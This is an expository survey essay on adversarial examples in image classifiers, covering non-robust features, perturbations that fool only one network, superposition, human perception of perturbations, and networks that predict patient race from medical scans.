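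Whether a faithful explanation has to include patterns that people cannot see depends on what counts as meaningful. Suppose an engineer truthfully reports that a network's label depends on detail finer than two pixels. Anyone can understand that statement, but it doesn't give a reason that a person would have for calling the animal a cat. So the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues applies to human reconstructions, which have to offer reasons of that kind, but not to every explanation. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, so an account that leaves out a hidden pattern is nearly faithful if the pattern contributes very little to the decision.

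### Whether the model used the pattern on a given picture

How much an ordinary model relies on these features is the hardest part to establish. The relabelling experiments show that non-robust features are enough for fair accuracy but, like partial-input baselines, they do not show how much an ordinary network uses those features on a particular photograph. The hidden patterns may also be stronger in the relabelled pictures than in any natural one, because the search for a perturbation continues until they strongly indicate the target class.

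The two-cue example shows that an attack can succeed through a cue that never decides an ordinary case. If the visible cue has a weight of 0.80 and the hidden one a weight of 0.10, the hidden cue can add or subtract only 0.10 on ordinary pictures, which is too little to change the answer. But an attacker who may change each measurement by 0.1 can lower the hidden cue from +1 to −9 and the visible one from +1 to 0.90, which makes the score 0.80 × 0.90 − 0.10 × 9, or −0.18. An observer who saw only the attack might wrongly reject a reconstruction based on the visible cue, even though it would have been correct for every unaltered picture.

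A better test changes the hidden feature only as much as it varies in natural pictures, here from +1 to −1. The network with weights of 0.80 and 0.10 then scores 0.70 and gives the same answer, while the one with weights of 0.80 and 0.90 scores −0.10 and gives a different one. Doing this with a real photograph requires locating the hidden feature first, so researchers have used rougher methods.

One test uses adversarial training to discourage a network from using non-robust features, then measures how much accuracy it loses. Mouton and colleagues found losses of 2 to 12 percentage points on their medical images. On the tissue slides, for example, accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. The loss is only a rough measure of how much the network relied on these features, because it may have used them even for images it could have classified without them, and adversarial training may change the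 network in other ways.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on each of 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.6%. Only the standard network was right on 10.0%, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.3%. The researchers interpret the 10.0% as photographs on which non-robust features helped the standard network, and the 4.3% as photographs on which those features led it to a wrong answer.

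They then filtered fine detail out of the photographs and ran the standard network again. It still correctly classified 85.1% of the photographs that both networks had originally got right, so it did not need the finest detail for most of these. It also correctly classified 31.8% of those that only the other network had originally got right. With a stronger filter, it correctly classified 23.7% of the photographs that only the standard network had originally got right.

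Some of these changes would happen whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues selected the groups by the network's own answers, so any disturbance could only lower the 100% and raise the 0%. Many of the photographs may be borderline cases. There were 2,140 photographs that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly. When the researchers cropped 2% from the edges, 738 photographs left this group and 873 others joined it. Two standard networks trained from different random starting points would also disagree about some photographs, and counting those would show how many disagreements to expect without any difference in robustness.

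In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from photographs that the standard network had misclassified and combined it with the coarse structure of photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network repeated the original wrong label for only 0.17% of the combinations, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. When they recombined the fine detail with the coarse structure of its own photograph, the network repeated its error 99.9% of the time. The fine detail evidently misled the network only in combination with the rest of the same photograph, so an observer could not treat it as a cue that, like snow, works wherever it appears.

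## Deciding whether a perturbation reveals a pattern in the data or a fault in one network

When a tiny change to a photograph makes a network label a dog as an aeroplane, the cause may be a pattern in the training data or a fault in that network. The change may have added a cue that is correlated with aeroplanes in the training photographs. If so, an observer can find the cue by studying the data, other networks trained on the same data have probably learned it too, and the network may rely on it for unaltered photographs. If the change instead hit a fault, this particular network gives a wrong answer for reasons that can't be found in the data. The observer then has to examine the network to explain the mistake, but her reconstruction of its ordinary decisions could still be right.

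The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations made in the usual way carry patterns in the data, because new networks learned from those perturbations to classify ordinary photographs. The experiments did not show that every perturbation carries such patterns.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

The usual way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which lowers the network's loss for the target class in small steps. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that these steps can add genuine features of the target class to the image. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue background, so a search that starts from a picture of a dog and aims for "aeroplane" may well make the picture bluer.

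To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points, and searched for the altered picture x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, original class)

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others and L is the loss. The first term rewards fooling f, and the second rewards leaving the others with the right answer. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search.

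He also repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with deterministic targets. The table's last two columns show how often a network trained on those pictures labelled unmodified test photographs correctly and how often it gave them the next label in the list.

| Limit applies to | Search | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct label after relabelling | Shifted label after relabelling |
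|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each colour value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| The total change | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| The total change | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but almost never fooled a new one. A new network trained on the perturbed pictures learned the rule that a person would learn from them, and learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations.

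The PGD rows also qualify the original result, because the preference for hidden patterns depends on how the attacker searches. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the new network followed the hidden patterns more than twice as often as the visible ones. But when Nakkiran limited the change to each colour value, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one.

Nakkiran's second demonstration used data that contain no fragile pattern. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands very large perturbations of these pictures. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of them. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but training continued until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation about a hundredth the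 size of those the brightness rule withstands then flipped the network's answer for almost every test picture. Fitting the wrong labels had made it fragile, so looking for a pattern that separates black from white would not have revealed the weakness.

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team in the online journal *Distill*, wrote that they had never meant to deny that faults can cause adversarial examples. They claimed that repairing faults will not remove the problem as long as networks also learn useful non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's result supports the link between transfer and predictive patterns, because other networks learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to fool them. They also conceded that a dataset may contain a useful non-robust feature that not every model learns, perhaps because only certain architectures can, which matters to anyone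 who plans to study the data instead of the network.

Studying the data also has to mean more than looking at it. Nakkiran noted that the original experiment implies a way to sabotage a training set. Suppose that someone perturbs every training picture imperceptibly towards the next class but leaves all the labels correct. By the same reasoning as before, a network trained on these pictures should call cats "bird" and dogs "deer", and by the original figures it should give such shifted labels to 43.7% of ordinary photographs. A person who inspected the training set would find nothing wrong with the pictures or the labels. (Nakkiran derived this from the published numbers and did not run it.)

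### Visible features that leak into the relabelled pictures

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the success with random targets could come from visible features that the perturbations had slightly strengthened. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and verified mathematically that they met his standard of robustness. He then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those ten features.

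With random targets, this classifier was right on 23.5% of untouched photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Goh compared the figure with 88%, but that appears to be the original network's accuracy on Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was 63.3%. Subtracting the 10 points expected from guessing leaves 13.5 and 53.3 points, so visible features could explain about a quarter of the network's accuracy above chance. The true share may be higher, because Goh used only linear features and described his figure as a weak lower bound.

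With deterministic targets, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the deterministic experiment is more reliable and that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they ran that version partly because they were worried about leakage.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might merely be copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features was what they had in mind. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on this mistake will learn the same association. This helps the second network recognize frogs in real photographs only because the association holds there too. If the first network had relied on a feature that didn't predict the label,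 the second would have done badly on ordinary photographs.

### Whether the patterns help other kinds of training

A pattern can predict labels without being good for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, researchers asked whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They built two versions of CIFAR-10 by the method behind the robustified pictures, one with robust features and one with non-robust features. Then they trained networks on each version in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the others, the network learned to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of one picture (contrastive learning), to fill in missing patches, or to remove added noise (a diffusion model). A simple linear classifier then used each network's internal representation to predict the labels. The researchers calculated

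relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the altered version / accuracy after training on ordinary pictures

Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained with labels do about equally well on pictures with robust features and pictures with non-robust features. The other training methods give sharply different results for the two. Under contrastive learning, relative usefulness was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.433 for the non-robust ones. The worst results across all four methods were 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

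Perturbations also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features.

That conclusion depends on what "real" means. A cue that helps only with predicting labels still affects the decisions of a network trained to predict them, and those are the decisions an observer of a classifier wants to explain. But the result does change where she should look, because the patterns a network learns depend on its training objective as well as the data. If a perturbation fools several classifiers but not a network trained to fill in patches, the classifiers may share a cue that training on labels encourages.

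### Comparing the attacked network with its copies

An observer who has one perturbed picture needs a way to tell which kind of weakness it exploits. Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. They trained four copies of the attacked network, with the same design and training procedure but different random starting points, and averaged the probabilities that the copies gave to each label. If the perturbation changes this average, it has altered something that the copies learned too. If the average hardly moves, the weakness belongs mostly to the attacked network. Their score is

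score = JS(original, perturbed) / typical JS between ordinary pictures of the two classes

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the copies' average outputs for two pictures. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score near 1 means that the copies find the original and the perturbed picture about as different as ordinary members of the two classes.

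Suppose there are only two labels and the copies give "cat" a probability of 95% for ordinary cats and 5% for ordinary dogs. A perturbation that lowers this probability for a cat from 95% to 90% scores about 0.10, and one that lowers it to 30% scores about 0.72.

The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD under different limits on how much any colour value could change, measured in steps of 1/255 of the full range. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack and the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10.

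| Limit | Standard network: accuracy | Standard network: scores below 0.10 | Adversarially trained: accuracy | Adversarially trained: scores below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The smallest perturbations that work are thus the most likely to exploit a fault. With a limit of one step, most successful perturbations barely affected the copies, but with a limit of eight, almost all successful ones affected them. Crawford and colleagues think PGD favours shared patterns once the limit allows, because those patterns shape the loss it follows. A one-step change that fools a network therefore reveals rather little about the data.

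The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.10 for convenience and expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of weakness. The method also depends on copies trained from different starting points making similar decisions. If training runs differ a lot, a low score could mean that the attacked network learned a real pattern that its copies missed.

### Flipping, cropping and flat ground

A quicker check, which needs no copies, is to change the perturbed pictures at random and see whether they keep the target label. Crawford and colleagues trained their network on pictures that they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated slightly and recoloured, so the features it learned should survive such changes. They made one set of perturbed pictures with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's method, then applied the same random changes to both. The target label remained on 95.1% of the ordinary perturbed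 pictures but only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, 85.7% of which returned to their original label.

An observer could test a single suspicious picture the same way. If its label reverts after a slight crop, the cause is more likely a fault in the network. The check works only if the network was trained with such changes, and the result depends on how strong the changes are. The experiment also compared two extreme cases, so it offers little guidance about a picture that keeps the target label after about half the crops.

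Perturbations that don't transfer seem to sit in narrow pits in the loss, which a small random change is enough to escape. Plots of the loss around several perturbed pictures showed a sharp minimum for this kind. For perturbations that also moved the copies, the loss curved about as gently as it does around ordinary photographs. This suggested training with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for network weights where small changes do not raise the loss much. At a limit of one step, it cut the share of perturbations scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed the same, at an average of 0.013 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are at least partly separate.

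The score also helps explain why robustified pictures, from which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove non-robust features, protected a network much less than adversarial training did. At a limit of eight steps, Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was still right on 61.6% of photographs, while a network trained in the ordinary way on robustified pictures was right on 2.0%. Most of the successful perturbations against the second network moved patterns that its copies shared, and only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Faults, which robustified pictures might not protect against, therefore explain little of the gap. The network had evidently learned non-robust features again from pictures meant to contain none. Crawford and colleagues infer that the features a network uses depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on the dataset.

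### Interference between stored features

A third account places the weakness in how a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers think of a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more features if it lets the directions overlap. This is *superposition*. The final layer of ResNet-18, for instance, distinguishes a thousand ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

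reading of j = aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ × (overlap of i and j)

where each a is the strength with which a feature is present. The sum is interference. On ordinary inputs it stays small because few features are present at once, and the network can learn to ignore small readings.

An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose that feature j overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and that the network ignores readings of j below 0.25. An ordinary picture that contains two of the 50 at a full strength of 1 produces a reading of 0.2, which the network ignores. But if an attacker starts with a picture that contains none of the 51 features and raises the strength of each by just 0.05, the reading becomes 0.05 + 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.30, which is above the threshold. People could recognise all 51 features individually, but no person would take this combination as evidence for j,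 and it could easily look like noise.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the account on miniature networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and then recover them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared, since networks pack in more features when each one is rare. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, apart from one dip. When they instead trained the networks adversarially, superposition fell. These results are evidence of causation in both directions for these networks, although changing how often features appear also changes the inputs under attack.

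In ResNet-18, a real image network, the researchers could test only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody had a way to set superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. This shows at most that robust training reduces superposition, not that superposition made the ordinary network fragile.

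*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence of cause. Each input in its artificial task contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation and count only real mistakes. When the network's middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size they tried. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between features (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). Superposition is thus enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues add that it is not necessary, so finding a perturbation does not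 establish that superposition caused it.

They also varied how evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, networks arranged their features differently in each training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the evidence occurred together in a strong pattern, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

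In the artificial task, every input was genuine evidence for its own class, yet a perturbation could fool one network after another because they had all stored the evidence in a similar way. In the test with copies, a high score on Crawford and colleagues' measure therefore rules out a quirk of one network, but it doesn't establish whether the copies share a predictive pattern or a way of storing evidence that the data encouraged. To find out which they share, an observer would have to examine the inside of the networks as well as the data.

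Results from image networks are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the output. An attack that changed a network's answer from "truck" to "car" also pushed it away from "horse" and towards "ship". When the narrowed layer had only two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted such side effects well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded, so overlap in that layer explains little about those attacks. Without any narrowing, strengthening weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, could raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference can therefore matter even when the layer isn't narrowed, though weight decay may also change other things.

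In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he called non-robust. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested. If real networks do the same, superposition falls because they have fewer features to store. But the design almost guarantees this result. Elimadi set the size of the attack at a tenth of the average size of the whole input, which the strong features dominate. In his setting with the rarest features, that was about five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so keeping the weak features could hardly have helped. The networks also only had to reproduce their input, so the weak features weren't cues to a label.

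The main evidence against a simple version of the account comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share pᵢ of a layer's total activity and calculated

effective features = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

One measure of superposition divides the effective number of features in a layer by the number of neurons. Four equally active features count as four, so in a layer of two neurons the ratio is 2. By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making networks more robust. Superposition tended to increase when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but it fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

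That contradicts the prediction that robustness always comes with less superposition. It is compatible with Stevinson and colleagues' finding that superposition can create vulnerability, since a network might store more features but arrange them so that they interfere less harmfully. It may also be compatible with the ResNet-18 result, because Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, a much harder task than the ones on which Bereska and colleagues saw the number of features increase. However, the two teams measured superposition differently, and neither directly changed superposition in a full-sized image network.

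### Whether the patterns are meaningless

Even if a perturbation alters a pattern in the data, that pattern may still make sense to people. The 2021 study *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* links many non-robust features to small parts of things that people recognise, and describes these features as entangled with robust ones. Crawford and colleagues draw on the study to explain why the robustified pictures failed to stay robust. If a network builds its feature for a cat's face out of many small, fragile details, a picture that preserves the face also preserves those details, and a new network can learn them separately.

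The philosopher Cameron Buckner gave a different reason for caution in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). He argued that some of these patterns may be artifacts of how networks process data, rather than dataset artifacts in the earlier sense, and that people might learn to understand and use them. Lens flare in a photograph is a familiar example of a processing artifact. The streak of light was not in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use it to tell where the sun was.

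Interference between stored features might be an artifact of this kind. Stevinson and colleagues could predict the direction of an attack from how those features overlapped in their artificial networks, so the effect has an explanation that people can follow and test. But that explanation describes the geometry of a layer, and an observer could not have reached it by asking what would make her call a truck a car.

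## Finding out whether people can perceive the cue

Experiments on networks can show that a pattern predicts the label and that a network has learned it, but finding out whether people can perceive the pattern requires testing people. An observer who sees no difference between two versions of a photograph may still perceive the cue, because it can affect her choices without her noticing.

Whether a person can perceive the cue also depends on what she has to do with it. The cue may *influence* her, so that she chooses "cat" slightly more often when it is there. She may be able to *recognise* it, by naming it or pointing it out when asked. Or she may be able to use it to *predict* the target model, which requires knowing how it affects the model's output. A person can be influenced by a cue without being able to recognise it, and can recognise it without being able to predict what the model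 will do.

### A fraction of a second to look

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations influence people who have too little time to see the pictures well. They searched for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, because one that fools several networks is more likely to fool another, and perhaps a person too. They also put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the search would rely less on detail that people physically cannot see. The perturbations could change each colour value by up to 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People could notice a change of that size, but anyone with time to look could generally still recognise a cat.

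Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. They pressed one of two buttons to say whether the picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Some pictures were unaltered, and some had a perturbation towards the other class. The control pictures had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, which should degrade a picture about as much. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

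People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones. Many people judged more than one pair of classes, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and pair. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a first experiment with the same perturbation size and the same number of people for each pair, so it probably reports the same data. It gives the average increase in errors as 4 to 9 percentage points.

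The upright perturbation might have covered the parts of the picture that distinguish a dog from a cat. A separate group with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors with it (13.5% against 8.9%), so covered details may explain some of the increase. But Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane with a perturbation of 40 steps towards "dog", which people had to label as a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target of the perturbation more than half the time, which wouldn't happen if the perturbation only covered details.

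### Unlimited time and two versions to compare

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the changes to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose which was more like, for example, a cat. Both versions show the same object, so the choice can't be based on the object alone, and a slight influence from the perturbation may be detectable. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. The table uses a cat and an omelette as examples, and its last column gives the 95% confidence interval.

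| First version | Second version | Choices of the first version, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered to raise networks' score for "cat" | The same cat, altered to lower that score | 3 to 5 points |
| An omelette, altered towards "cat" | The same omelette, with that alteration mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| An omelette, altered towards "cat" | The same omelette, altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

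Each comparison rules out an explanation that another leaves open. In the first, an alteration could make the cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The second mirrors the alteration, which keeps its size and texture the same, but people might choose whichever version looks more distorted. In the third, people saw the same pair of pictures with different questions, and their choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the sharper or more distorted picture. However, "Which omelette looks more like a cat?" is an odd question, and people may interpret it in different ways.

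Even a change of two steps produced a reliable preference. At that size, people in the third comparison chose the predicted version on 52% of trials, while a network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3%. A rough way to read these figures is to suppose that someone detects the cue on a share s of the trials and guesses on the rest. Her score is then

s + (1 − s)/2

which gives s = 0.04 for the people and about 0.71 for the network. An effect as small as 52% is also invisible to the person it affects. She would need to make about 2,400 judgements before such a score fell outside the range that guessing produces 95% of the time. An observer who tries a dozen pictures on herself will learn nothing about whether the cue influences her.

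The researchers also tried to find out what people were responding to. They compared perturbations made with convolutional networks to ones made with self-attention networks, which can relate any part of a picture to any other. The self-attention perturbations contained stronger edges, which often followed the outlines in the photograph, and people more often judged pictures with these perturbations to be like the target. But the difference in edge strength between two pictures only weakly predicted which one people chose (ρ = 0.16), so edges explain at most part of their choices.

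### Shapes hidden in the noise

A perturbation on its own, enlarged in contrast until it is visible, usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that it often contains a recognisable shape, which people miss because it is incomplete and because the noise covers it. To remove the noise, they took one photograph, made perturbations of it with many networks, and averaged them:

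V(x) = (1/mn) × sum over i and j of Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the perturbation made with network i, and Nᵢⱼ is a little random noise added to the photograph x so that each network can produce several slightly different perturbations. With m = 270 networks and n = 10 copies per network, the average combines 2,700 perturbations. If the noise in these perturbations is independent across networks, averaging over 270 networks makes it about 16 times weaker (the square root of 270), while a pattern shared by all the networks keeps its full strength.

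The averaged perturbations usually showed the object in the photograph, with light and dark reversed. The attack only had to push networks away from the right label, not toward a particular wrong one, and fading the object into its surroundings is a sensible way to do that. Menn and colleagues showed people 200 averaged perturbations, without the photographs, and asked them to choose from 20 labels. Twelve people judged each quarter of the set. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each quarter, people named the object correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

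That is strong evidence that people can recognise the average, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise a single perturbation, which Menn and colleagues did not test. The network VGG-16, which was not used to make the perturbations, named the object in 56.0% of the averages but in only 5.5% of the perturbations made with one network. A person looking at a perturbed photograph is shown only one faint perturbation, on top of a picture that draws attention away from it.

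Menn and colleagues also argue that the recognisable shapes cause much of the perturbation's effect on networks. Four test networks correctly labelled 81.8% of the photographs. Applying only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Applying only the part outside the outline, which covered a larger area, lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. But the researchers counted everything inside the outline as recognisable, including any fine detail that nobody could make sense of, so the comparison shows which part of the perturbation is more effective, but not whether people can recognise it.

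### Perceiving a cue without predicting the label

A person may feel a slight pull towards "cat", or see a shark in an averaged perturbation, and still be unable to predict a network's answer. People choosing between two omelette pictures were given the label and only had to say which picture suited it better. Someone predicting a classifier's answer has one picture and perhaps a thousand possible labels. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered pictures, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. If they had predicted a network's answers the same way, they would mostly have given the true class, which is wrong whenever the attack succeeds.

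Recognising the shape does not always help either. In one of Menn and colleagues' examples, a network labelled a photograph "tree frog" with 87.5% confidence, and the averaged perturbation contained the outline of a frog. After they subtracted this shape from the photograph, the network labelled the result "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence. Someone who saw the frog in the perturbation might guess that subtracting it would lower the network's confidence in "tree frog", but would have little reason to expect "African chameleon".

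Attacks that aim at a particular label can leave better clues. When the researchers averaged perturbations that pushed a hen towards "cock", the crest grew larger and redder, and a Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and bolder stripes. A person could name these changes, and they point to the right answer. For unlike classes, such as a car and a snake, the perturbations differed between networks and tended to cancel out when averaged. Menn and colleagues' 80.7% covers none of these cases, because it comes only from untargeted attacks.

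To test whether people can predict a model's labels, researchers would show them one picture at a time, ask which label the model gave it, and score the answers on pictures the model got wrong. They would also need a second group who just say what they see, because people matched AlexNet's labels for fooling images equally well whether or not they were trying to predict them.

### Race in medical scans

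The people in these experiments had no special training, so they might have missed cues that an expert would catch. Radiologists spend many years learning what to look for in a scan, and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a widespread belief among them that a patient's race is almost impossible to tell from a scan. The researchers trained networks to identify it, using patients' self-reported race as labels and treating race as a social rather than biological category.

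They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For a network that scores how likely each patient is to be Black, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for Black patients on held-out scans from the collection used for training and on scans from other collections.

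| Scan | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| X-ray of the neck, from the side | 0.92 | – |
| X-ray of the hand | 0.87 or 0.91 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

(The paper has two figures for hands.) The second column matters because a network that relied on one hospital's equipment or habits should do badly elsewhere, and these networks performed as well or nearly as well elsewhere on chest X-rays.

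Gichoya and colleagues then searched for the feature responsible. Shrinking chest X-rays to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels it was better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. A filter that kept only fine detail left the AUC high even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. No region of the body was essential. The researchers divided the X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid, and in most cases a single square gave almost the same performance as the whole picture. When they covered the regions that saliency maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or more.

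In several of these tests, the researchers trained networks on the degraded scans, as in a partial-input baseline. The results show that information about race is present in many parts of the scan and at many levels of detail, but not which of these a network given the whole scan relies on.

The other half of the search looked for patient characteristics that might reveal race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, to eliminate differences in bone density, barely changed the networks' performance. However, a network trained on X-rays in which diseases were equally distributed reached an AUC of only 0.75. This could mean that signs of disease supply part of the signal, but the balanced training set may also have been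 much smaller.

The researchers could not name the cue. Experts may still be able to perceive it, though the paper's conclusion suggests otherwise, because a shared belief that a task is impossible is weaker evidence than a test of people who have tried it, ideally with practice.

### The reply that confounders explain it

A *confounder* is a trait of the patient or the scan that happens to go with the label, as snow went with wolves. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, argue that networks can predict race by detecting confounders such as age and sex. They used heart ultrasound videos from two American medical centres, Stanford and Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Stanford predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.93 there and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, its AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71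 at Cedars-Sinai.

They then built training sets in which race went with sex to a degree that they chose. At a setting of 80%, for example, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the others were women. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a network recognises sex correctly 90% of the time, knows nothing else, and labels everyone it takes for a man "White". It will be right about race on

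0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

of the patients in a test set with the same imbalance. Across the experiments with age and sex, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and it approached the networks' AUC for age or sex itself as the imbalance became complete. Changing the share of each race in the same way made little difference to predictions of age or sex. A simple statistical model that used only the patients' recorded illnesses, without any images, also predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as a network trained on ultrasound from Cedars-Sinai.

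This is good evidence that confounders can produce a prediction of race, and that they may account for most of it in heart ultrasound. It doesn't show whether the same is true of X-rays, where the starting AUC is much higher and stays high when the hospital changes. Duffy and colleagues say they cannot extend their findings to other kinds of scan. But the low scores that Gichoya and colleagues got from recorded facts don't rule out confounding in X-rays. A chest X-ray shows much more of a patient's build than body-mass index does, and much that a hospital's list of diagnoses leaves out. Some combination of small, unrecorded differences could still explain the result, as Gichoya and colleagues allow.

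### Information that a model holds but may not use

The practical worry is that networks that diagnose disease might use a patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues therefore also took a network trained to detect disease and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race from the same internal features, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that such networks are at risk of using race in a diagnosis.

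Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object that this test cannot show whether the diagnosis uses the information. The new last layer learns its own weights, and the features may serve two purposes at once. Suppose that a network computes two features, x₁ and x₂, and that

disease score = x₁ + x₂

race score = x₁ − x₂

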